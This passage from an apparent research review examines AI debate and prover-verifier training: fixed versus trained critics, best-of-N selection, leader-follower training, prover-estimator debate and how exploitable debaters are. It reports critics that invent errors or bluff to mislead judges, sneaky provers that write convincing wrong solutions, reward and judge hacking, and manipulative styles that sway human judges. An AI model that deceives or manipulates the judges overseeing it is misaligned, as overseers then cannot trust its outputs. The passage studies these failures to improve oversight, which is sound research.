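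The judges differed too. DeepMind's judge reasoned at length about each solution, and without this reasoning, the critic's bluffs started to work. A small judge that is easily swayed by strong language may be enough to produce the behaviour that Wells and colleagues saw, although their stronger judge only slowed it.

Each team varied some of these factors separately, including the strength of the judge. But neither matched its settings to the other's, so it is unclear which differences matter most. Rerunning the open-weight experiment with 100-word critiques would be a simple first test.

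### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In DeepMind's experiment, the reward influenced the critic's honesty more than the prompt did. The critic became equally adversarial whether it was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to find the strongest evidence against them. Wells and colleagues also blame the incentives for their critic's spurious attacks, but they had not yet tested how much prompting for truth-seeking mattered. Both teams consider the possibility that a dishonest critic is acceptable.

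The argument for tolerating a critic that lies is that users never see its output, because Kenton and colleagues would deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues one side as strongly as possible whatever the truth. A critic that lies can still be useful in training, provided that its attacks work better on wrong answers than on right ones. A proposer trained against unfair attacks may even learn to explain its answers more clearly.

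Some results support this view. Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving while the critic misled the judge. In another DeepMind experiment, the prompts told both players to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. The proposer, however, soon stopped following its instructions and solved the problems, reaching roughly the same peak accuracy as in debates without such prompts.

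But whether attacks work better on wrong answers depends on the judge and can change during training. In the toy debate, a critic that attacks the wording makes slick answers more successful than rigorous ones. Mathematics problems with a definite final answer may be unusually safe, because a competent judge can check the result. On a question of policy or research strategy, the judge may have much less evidence for rejecting a confident false accusation. Kenton and colleagues write that the critic's hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

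Sharing weights also means that the deployed proposer is the same model that learned to write misleading critiques, with a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate's main benefit for alignment is to avoid rewarding misconduct, because models rewarded for misconduct in training may generalise it to other situations. By the same argument, rewarding a critic for deceiving the judge could do harm. Separate weights would keep the critic out of the deployed model but double the memory needed. Neither team has reported whether the trained proposers became less honest outside debates.

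Replacing the model judge with people would not necessarily remove the problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. Two language models each accused a different suspect, and in most debates one of them used one of four manipulative styles: logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. On average, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong, though no single style had a statistically significant effect on its own.

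This experiment may exaggerate the danger a trained critic poses to its opponent. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the other side never called out the manipulation. A proposer with a rebuttal could warn the judge, as DeepMind's proposers sometimes did. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six model judges. On the other hand, the manipulative speeches came from prompts, and reinforcement learning against human verdicts might find more effective tactics.

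## Fixed critics compared with trained critics

Training a critic can teach it to mislead the judge as well as to find errors. A developer could avoid this by prompting a critic with fixed weights and training only the proposer. This would also take less compute and probably be more stable. But self-play, fictitious play and PSRO all rely on the opponent improving too, which a fixed critic does not do.

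In the toy debate, the effect of fixing the critic depends on which critic the developer chooses. If the critic checks the algebra half the time, the proposer gets 0.6 for rigour and 0.5 for slickness, so it learns to be always rigorous. If the critic checks a quarter of the time, the proposer gets 0.5 for rigour and 0.6 for slickness, so it learns to be always slick. Both proposers are exploitable, but the rigorous one is more honest than the equilibrium proposer, which is slick half the time. Theory alone therefore can't show whether a fixed critic is good enough.

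### Best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) of Arcadia Alignment compared fixed and improving critics without training either player. They used best-of-N selection, sampling several outputs and keeping the one with the best score. Like reinforcement learning, this favours outputs that score well, but it leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers can also set the strength of selection separately for each player.

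For each question, the model writes N solutions and then M critiques of each solution. The judge reads every pair and gives J(a, c), its probability that solution a is correct after reading critique c. Suppose a player draws n outputs at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the best. The output with rank k, where N is the best rank, is then chosen with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

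The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below k. With n = 1, all outputs are equally likely, so there is no optimisation.

The calculation starts with the critic. It ranks the critiques of each solution by how far they lower the judge's score, and the formula, with m draws from M critiques, gives each critique a probability P(c | a). The value of the solution is

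V(a) = Σ P(c | a) · J(a, c)

where the sum runs over its critiques. The proposer then ranks the solutions by V and applies the formula with n draws. As n and m grow, the proposer settles on the solution that survives its most damaging critique best.

For example, suppose there are three solutions with three critiques each.

| Solution | Judge's scores after the three critiques | Value with an unoptimised critic (m = 1) | Value with a best-of-2 critic |
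|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B: wrong but well written | 0.95, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| C: wrong and careless | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Given three critiques, a best-of-2 critic picks the most damaging with probability 5/9, the next with 3/9 and the mildest with 1/9. Only one critique exposes the flaw in solution B. The unoptimised critic picks that critique too rarely, so B has the highest value. The best-of-2 critic picks it more often, so A, the correct solution, ranks first. A best-of-2 proposer then picks A 56% of the time, compared with 33% under the unoptimised critic. A best-of-10 proposer picks A 98% of the time with the best-of-2 critic and 2% with the unoptimised one.

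Optimising the critic helps here only because it changes how the solutions rank. If the middle critique of B had also exposed the flaw and left a score of 0.35, A would already rank first with the unoptimised critic. Optimising the critic would then lower B's value further without making the proposer more accurate.

### Adding a critic helped, but optimising it did not

Gould and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. The judge answered only "yes" or "no", and its score came from the probabilities of those two words. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles). Sonnet solved each one in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts. Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and, in the longer debates,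 20 rebuttals per critique, so each question in the longer debates required more than 50,000 calls to the debater.

Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell as the proposer's win rate rose, so selection alone produced judge hacking. An unoptimised critic reduced the hacking on the programming and Lean problems, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

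Replacing the unoptimised critic with a best-of-10 critic made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions. Letting the judge reason before answering the programming problems didn't change the conclusion either.

The average covers questions with different results. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding numerical counterexamples. On another, it did harm because even the best critics couldn't find a counterexample that worked, so selection could only favour whichever unsuccessful attack the judge found most convincing.

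One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks, because the strong critique convinced the judge with a wrong calculation. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique included a test of the formula on a centre with two neighbours. The result was 6 steps, which matched the formula, and the critique left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong critique gave 4 steps for the same network, and the score fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the formula was also wrong.

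### Why the null result is weak

Gould and colleagues don't conclude that optimising the critic is useless. As selection gets stronger, their estimates depend on fewer critiques and become noisier. For example, in a pool of 50 critiques, a best-of-10 critic picks one of the ten most damaging 89% of the time. With rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly on the programming problems, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether it did.

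The proposer may also have been under too little pressure. Its accuracy was near the maximum in some settings, and it never clearly learned to beat the unoptimised critic. Gould and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer can do so, or on harder questions. They also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.

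In a follow-up analysis posted under the article, sampling more critiques helped a great deal, but mostly because averaging the judge's scores over many critiques made them less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The unoptimised critic was therefore a strong baseline, because each solution's value was an average over a whole pool of critiques, whereas in reinforcement learning a solution may face only one.

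### When an untrained critic helps

An untrained critic doesn't help every judge. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid-puzzle test. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic.

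The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Like the Matthews correlation coefficient, macro-F1 penalises a judge that accepts every solution. The last two columns of the table below show how often the judge checked the solution for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
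|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

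Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the debaters had written. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

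*When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. But in one of the five, the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it read only the solution. Its macro-F1 was 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy there came from undoing the harm of a one-sided argument.

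A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree is part of a "scaffolded grader", not an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game was not adversarial. This limits what their results imply for training, because the judges relied heavily on the critic's honesty. With the larger Qwen pair on programming, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, although some of this gap may reflect difficulty, since the critic probably erred on harder problems. If training rewarded that critic for every rejection, this reliance would make the judge easy to hack.

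### Language-model games with fixed opponents

Work outside debate provides further evidence that fixed opponents stop being useful. *SPIRAL* trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, and compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Training against the random player caused performance to collapse. Training against the two language models helped at first, but progress levelled off once the learner found ways to exploit them.

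| Training step | Win rate of the model trained against Gemini, against Gemini | Win rate of the self-play model, against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

SPIRAL presents these figures as evidence that the first model was exploiting Gemini while the second kept learning. The win rates alone can't show this, because a model that was getting better would also beat Gemini more often, and self-play would stay near 50% even if learning had stopped. The better evidence is that self-play produced larger gains on tests outside training. After self-play on all three games, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

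Self-play also depended on role-conditioned advantage estimation, the correction that subtracts a separate average reward for each role. The researchers keep a running average b for each role in each game and update it after every reward R:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

where α is the weight on the old average. A single average for both roles would be zero, because their rewards always cancel, and subtracting it would change nothing.

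Without the correction, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%. An experiment without such a correction could therefore make trained opponents look worse than they are.

Two other experiments found that the advantage of a trained partner grows over time. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a coach to talk to a simulated client. Early on, a coach whose client also trained scored about 0.06 points higher than a coach with a frozen client. By the twelfth round, the gap was about 1.15 points. Once the coach with the frozen client could handle everything that client did, the judge gave all its replies similarly high scores, which left it little to learn from. However, the comparison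 favours the co-trained coach, because the test clients came from its training run. In *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026), a model solved problems set by another model. The solver stopped improving after the second of six passes through training when the problem-setter was frozen, but kept improving when the problem-setter was also trained.

### A trained critic whose claims are checked

The closest comparison to debate is in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One model writes a biography or a program, and a critic names one likely error, such as a false date or a test the program would fail. An external validator checks that claim, so the critic can't win by sounding convincing. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the error is real, and otherwise the writer earns it.

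For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B, the researchers counted correct and incorrect facts after training with each kind of critic.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts instead of the validator's | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

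Training against the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly because the writer wrote less. Wu and colleagues call the improvement superficial. That seems too harsh, since the writer also made fewer errors than with the trained critic, and some users would prefer a shorter, safer biography. But the frozen critic became less useful as a training signal, because the writer soon survived about 81% of its challenges, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's.

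In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones. Training the critic had little effect on the final programs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, the writer scored 91.5% before training, 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained critic. The difference between the last two scores is two problems.

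### What could reconcile the results

The main conflict is between the results of Gould and colleagues, who found an unoptimised critic sufficient, and those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic. The critics' strength relative to the judges may explain much of this difference. Kenton and colleagues' debater was initially slightly worse than the judge at the problems, so a frozen critic of similar ability would probably have failed Elasky and colleagues' first condition. Gould and colleagues' critic was a much stronger model than their judge, which had to answer in one word. Their critic was also forbidden to concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training. But the strength of Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics is unknown, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

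How long the proposer trains probably matters too. In both *RLAC* and the health-coaching experiment, frozen opponents became less useful as the learner adapted. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a reason that also applies to helpful critics: feedback that suited an earlier version of a model may be redundant for a stronger one. Best-of-10 selection is more like early training than late training, because it can only choose among outputs that the model already produces fairly often. Some of Gould and colleagues' accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards, which they consider a possible early sign of hacking.

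Best-of-N selection also starts over on every question, so a proposer can't learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, as it can in reinforcement learning. This probably makes fixed critics look safer than they are. It may do the same for improving critics, because a best-of-10 critic can't learn to condemn every solution in the same harsh language, the way the critic trained by Wells and colleagues did.

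The results from *SPIRAL* and *RLAC* carry over only partly to debate because the reward is decided differently. In *SPIRAL*, the rules determine the winner, and in *RLAC*, a validator checks each claim, so a trained opponent can raise its reward mainly by playing better or finding real errors. In debate, it can also raise its reward by misleading the judge. The two experiments are therefore good evidence that fixed opponents become less useful as training continues, but poor evidence that training a critic against a fallible judge is a safe replacement.

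Kenton and colleagues' comparison also changes two things at once. Their trained critic shares weights with the proposer, so it gets better at mathematics as the proposer does, whether or not rewarding it for winning debates helps. A third condition could separate these effects by replacing the critic every few hundred steps with a frozen copy of the latest proposer, prompted to find errors but never rewarded for winning. If this worked as well as full debate training, the critic would need to keep up with the proposer but would not need to be rewarded for persuading the judge.

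## Provers trained in turns with their verifiers and estimators

One way to make the players take turns would be to replace the critic every few hundred steps. Another is to train one player faster, so that it adapts almost fully before the other changes. Both methods suit games in which the players have different jobs. In the games below, a prover writes an answer or argument, and a verifier or estimator assesses it. The verifier or estimator also learns, unlike the frozen judge in most debate experiments.

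### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the commitment that gives it the highest payoff after the follower's response. If the proposer leads in a zero-sum game, it therefore picks the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. If it can mix strategies freely, that payoff is the value of the game by von Neumann's theorem, so going first is no disadvantage. In the toy debate, the proposer gets 0.55 whether it leads or follows. If both players had to use pure strategies, it would get 0.4 by leading and 0.7 by following. The order can also matter in games that are not zero-sum.

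Only the leader's strategy has to be safe from exploitation. When a leading proposer is rigorous half the time, the critic's two attacks work equally well, so a critic that always attacks the wording is a valid follower, even though a proposer free to change its strategy could exploit it.

A developer can train towards such an equilibrium by letting the follower reach a best response before each update of the leader. This stops the toy proposer from circling, because the critic's best response always pushes it back towards a 50% probability of being rigorous. With a step size of 0.1, the proposer's probability of rigour ends up within 0.05 of the equilibrium and its exploitability stays at or below 0.015, but the critic's strategy never converges.

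Full best responses take a lot of compute, so in practice the follower usually just learns faster than the leader. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) requires the leader's learning rate to become negligible compared with the follower's, so that the leader in effect always faces a best response. A fixed speed advantage is a weaker condition. If the toy critic learns five times as fast as the proposer, in very small steps, the circle becomes an ellipse, and the proposer's probability of rigour can keep swinging by up to 0.17 on either side of the equilibrium, compared with 0.375 at equal speeds. If the critic learns a hundred times as fast, the swing is at most 0.04.

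The leader's own update may also need a correction. If u is now the leader's payoff, x is the leader's strategy and y* is the follower's reply to it, the leader's full gradient is

∂u/∂x + (dy*/dx) · ∂u/∂y

The second term accounts for how the follower will react. In a zero-sum game, it vanishes once the follower has reached a smooth best response, because small changes in y no longer affect the payoff. In other games, including or omitting it can lead to different equilibria.

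### Why the verifier should lead

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game about yes-or-no questions. The prover sends a single message and always argues for "yes", while a more limited verifier tries to give the right answer. Their interests coincide when the answer is yes and conflict when it is no, so the game is not zero-sum. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

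Whether equilibria have these properties depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies and see the question. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight orders.

| Order | Are the equilibria complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, then the prover and the question in either order | Always | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then the question | Some are | The verifier ignores the prover |
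| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No guarantee | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Any order in which the verifier sees the question before choosing (four orders) | No guarantee | The verifier's strategy is simply the answer to that question |

A small example shows why the prover should not commit to a strategy before the verifier does. The prover sees a bit and can either reveal it or send a blank, and its goal is for the verifier to output "1". If it commits to revealing every bit, the verifier accepts only the ones. If it commits to sending only blanks, the verifier can do no better than guess. The prover wins half the time either way, but its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of acceptance, which is infinite when rejection is certain. Sending blanks therefore gives it a lower expected loss. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after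 the propaganda tactic.

The same example shows the effect of the correction term. In the proof for simultaneous play, the verifier learns much faster than the prover, but the prover's gradient doesn't account for how the verifier will react. The prover learns to reveal every 1, because this gets a better response than a blank, and the verifier then learns to treat blanks as 0s. If the gradient accounts for the verifier's reaction, it points the other way and the prover ends up sending only blanks. So a speed difference alone doesn't determine which equilibrium training finds.

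Anil and colleagues did not compute this correction in their experiments, because it often takes too much computation. They alternated ordinary updates between the players, looked for a Nash equilibrium and then tested whether the verifier was sound. Although their theory makes the prover the follower, they updated the verifier five times per prover update on the bit task, which made training more stable. In a second task, the verifier saw only part of a small image and had to determine the colour of a plus sign in it. They began with one update for each player and gave the prover up to 15 updates once the verifier was doing well.

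To test soundness, they froze the verifier, then either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly. The verifiers still rejected at least 99% of false claims, whereas verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them. The image results come from the best of four runs, at a favourable checkpoint, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

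Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted to make solutions to grade-school mathematics problems more legible, meaning easier for people to check. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

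Each round has two phases:

1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The verifier's weights stay frozen while a new prover trains by reinforcement learning. The prompt tells it to be helpful, which means writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, which means writing convincing incorrect ones.

Both models restart from their initial weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes. The first verifier trains on solutions from the untrained base prover. Later verifiers train on a mixture of solutions from the base prover and the provers from all previous rounds. Each previous round contributes an equal share, and each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The next verifier therefore trains on examples of any trick that has worked, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

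Only the verifier's side resembles fictitious play, because each new verifier responds to roughly the average of past provers, while each prover trains only against the latest verifier. If the toy game is trained similarly, with the critic responding to the average of all past proposers and each proposer responding only to the latest critic, the average proposer converges to the equilibrium. But the critic ends up checking the algebra half the time instead of 37.5% of the time, and its average stays exploitable by 0.05 however long training continues. The theorem for fictitious play wouldn't cover the game of Kirchner and colleagues anyway, because the helpful prover and the verifier are partly on the same side.

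They prove that if the prover could use any deterministic strategy, a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium would exist exactly when the verifier was complete and sound. Their training procedure only partly follows this order of play. Each prover trains at length against a fixed verifier, as a follower should, but the verifier learns from past provers without anticipating the next one.

The reward that worked best also departed from the theorem. A solution that the verifier scored below average received −1, whether or not it suited the prover's role. An above-average solution earned its margin over the average if it suited the role and lost that amount if it didn't. Another reward followed the theorem more closely by putting correctness, or incorrectness for the sneaky prover, ahead of persuasion. With that reward, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style, so a verifier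 could score well by recognising the prover's role without learning to check the mathematics.

### What the provers gained and lost

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Provers trained only for correct answers became the most accurate, but their solutions grew long and hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised solutions. The helpful prover achieved about half of the accuracy gain, while its solutions stayed as easy to judge as the initial model's. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prover is called the legibility tax.

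The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers, only in the sneaky role, against the verifier from each round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable for several more rounds. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

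These results are from 2024 and cover one easy dataset. More importantly, training requires known answers to teach the verifier and to reward the prover. In debate, the judge's verdict has to replace those answers. The experiment therefore supports retraining a verifier against a growing set of attacks, but only where a developer can label the attacks correctly.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this by first training a solver for correctness, then freezing it and training a translator to put the solver's solutions into a checkable form. The game's equilibria correspond exactly to translators whose output is checkable and faithful to the solver's solution. In the experiments, training was stable and there was no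 legibility tax. Separating the two jobs also makes learning easier, because the translator doesn't have to get better at mathematics while its verifier changes.

### Verifiers that ask questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) lets the verifier and prover exchange several messages, so the verifier can request more detail on any part of the prover's argument that remains uncertain. The paper also shows that the equilibria of the 2021 game may not correspond to sound protocols if its restrictions on the players' strategies are removed. In the paper's own game, each player's loss depends on the worst case over all questions, not the average. A pair of strategies is then a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading.

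In the first experiment, a verifier must decide whether two small graphs have the same structure. It can pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other, which the prover can't reliably identify if the graphs differ. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while those limited to one message from the prover did not improve.

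The second experiment is closer to practical oversight. GPT-4o, as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini, as the verifier, discussed whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. The researchers trained both models for eight rounds by expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on selected examples of its own output. As in the work of Kirchner and colleagues, each round restarted from the original models, but here both players learned from the conversations of all previous rounds.

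Accuracy was about 11% higher than for a verifier trained alone. Part of this advantage may be due to a weak baseline. Expert iteration kept only conversations in which the verifier was right, which made a verifier that already accepted few programs accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the interactive methods changed little on average. With this change, every method failed less often on its hardest cases.

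Hammond and Adam-Day describe algorithms for finding Stackelberg equilibria, including a faster prover and an approximate correction term, but do not use them in either experiment. The results therefore show that learned conversations can help a verifier, but not that leader-follower training works better than other methods.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the prover leads. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the method in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. An ordinary critic would have to find the false subclaim to win, but the estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

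A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats. Human judgement settles the last claim.

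The prover earns money, so to speak, from the estimator's inconsistencies. In each round its reward is

s · a · (z − p)

The estimator's probability for the current claim is p, and a is 1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if it said p was too high, and 0 if it said p was about right. To get z, a trusted random draw picks answers to the subclaims using the estimator's probabilities, and z is 1 if those answers make the current claim true and 0 otherwise. In the last round, z comes from human judgement. The scale s grows each round, so later inconsistencies outweigh earlier ones. The prover also receives a small initial reward if its answer matches a draw from the estimator's first probability. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

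For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, then gives its subclaims probabilities under which the claim is true only 60% of the time. A prover that said 0.9 was too high earns 0.3s on average, and one that said it was too low loses the same amount.

The prover goes first because an honest prover with a suitable argument does well against every estimator, so it can safely commit. The estimator that defeats a dishonest prover depends on that prover, so the estimator has to go second. The current version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. But the construction uses the true answers, so it can't serve as a training method.

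Their main claim about training is that standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games are enough. If the prover can solve the subclaims and its arguments are stable, it answers almost all questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. The 2026 version corrects an error in the original paper's definition of stability.

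The theorem requires training to get very close to equilibrium. To keep the prover's error rate below 5ε in debates with d levels of subclaims, each player must be within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best payoff. For a claim about what most studies of a drug show, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate ρ = 4. With three levels and ε = 0.01, each player can fall short of its best payoff by only about 0.00004, while the reward in the last round can be as large as 1. Even an honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only about 0.004. Noise in an ordinary training run could easily hide differences this small.

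Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend making several estimator updates for each prover update, so that the prover always faces an estimator close to a best response. They add that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. That test works only if the estimator is close to a best response, since a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff against a weak estimator.

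### The first attempt at prover-estimator training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models this way on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from the earlier debate experiments. The prover and estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Larger commercial models acted as the oracle, judging whether subclaims were true. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 rounds of updates.

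Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its calibration kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had hardly changed. In a sample debate from a later run with 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's answers stayed close to 0.5 throughout.

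Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't match what gradient-based training can learn, and they call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale". They write in the abstract that agents converge to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or carry no information. But a prover that stays this close to its starting model hasn't converged, and most of the poor play was there before training. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about where the game's incentives would lead a prover that did learn.

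The size of the models is a simpler explanation. The theory assumes a prover that can break a claim into relevant subclaims and solve them, and a 1-billion-parameter model reading several thousand words apparently could not. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and neither showed clear learning, which is some evidence that size alone was not the problem. However, the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations, which took four days, and the prover was updated once every five iterations, for a total of 24 updates. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model of similar size to debate on the same dataset, but first fine-tuned it on thousands of example speeches.

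The estimator wasn't playing the game that the theorem describes either. It trained to minimise its Brier score,

(y − p)²

where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the oracle judged the subclaim true and 0 if not. In the protocol, the estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's, and only the last claim goes to a human. Guan and Hou also rewarded the prover for arguments leading to correct answers, so the game was no longer zero-sum. Training on labels should have made the estimator's job easier, since it got direct feedback on its probabilities. That it still didn't improve suggests that the models were too weak, or the oracle's labels too noisy, for the task. A mismatch between the game's incentives and its training can't explain why an estimator fails at ordinary supervised learning.

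Guan and Hou acknowledge many of these limits, including the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of any test of obfuscation. Their conclusion may still be right, because a theorem about equilibria doesn't show that training will find one. They propose to check the oracle first, then train the estimator on labelled subclaims until it is well calibrated, and only then train the prover, initially against a frozen estimator. Testing the protocol itself would require a further stage that trains the estimator on the game's own payoff instead of labels.

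## Measuring how exploitable a trained debater is

No published experiment appears to have measured how exploitable a trained language-model debater is. Exploitability can't be measured exactly, because that would require finding the best possible reply to everything the debater might write. A 100-word critique takes up about 130 tokens, and if each token could be any of 100,000, the judge would have 10^650 critiques to assess. A developer can only search for a strong reply and measure how much it gains. The best possible reply gains at least as much, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

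The table lists the available measures, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Opponents it tries | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play win rate | The current partner | Everything else, so it gives no bound |
| Tournament between checkpoints | Stored policies from the same run | Strategies that the run never found |
| Cross-play between independent runs | Policies from other runs | Strategies that no run found |
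| Best-of-N search | The most damaging of N sampled replies | Replies that the sampled model rarely writes |
| New adversary | A policy trained against the frozen debater | Weaknesses that training fails to reach |

### Matches between existing debaters

Suppose the toy proposer is rigorous half the time and the critic always checks the algebra. The judge accepts 55% of the proposer's answers, but a proposer that switched to constant rigour would get 80% accepted, so the pair's exploitability is 0.25. The self-play win rate doesn't show this, because it is also 55% at equilibrium.

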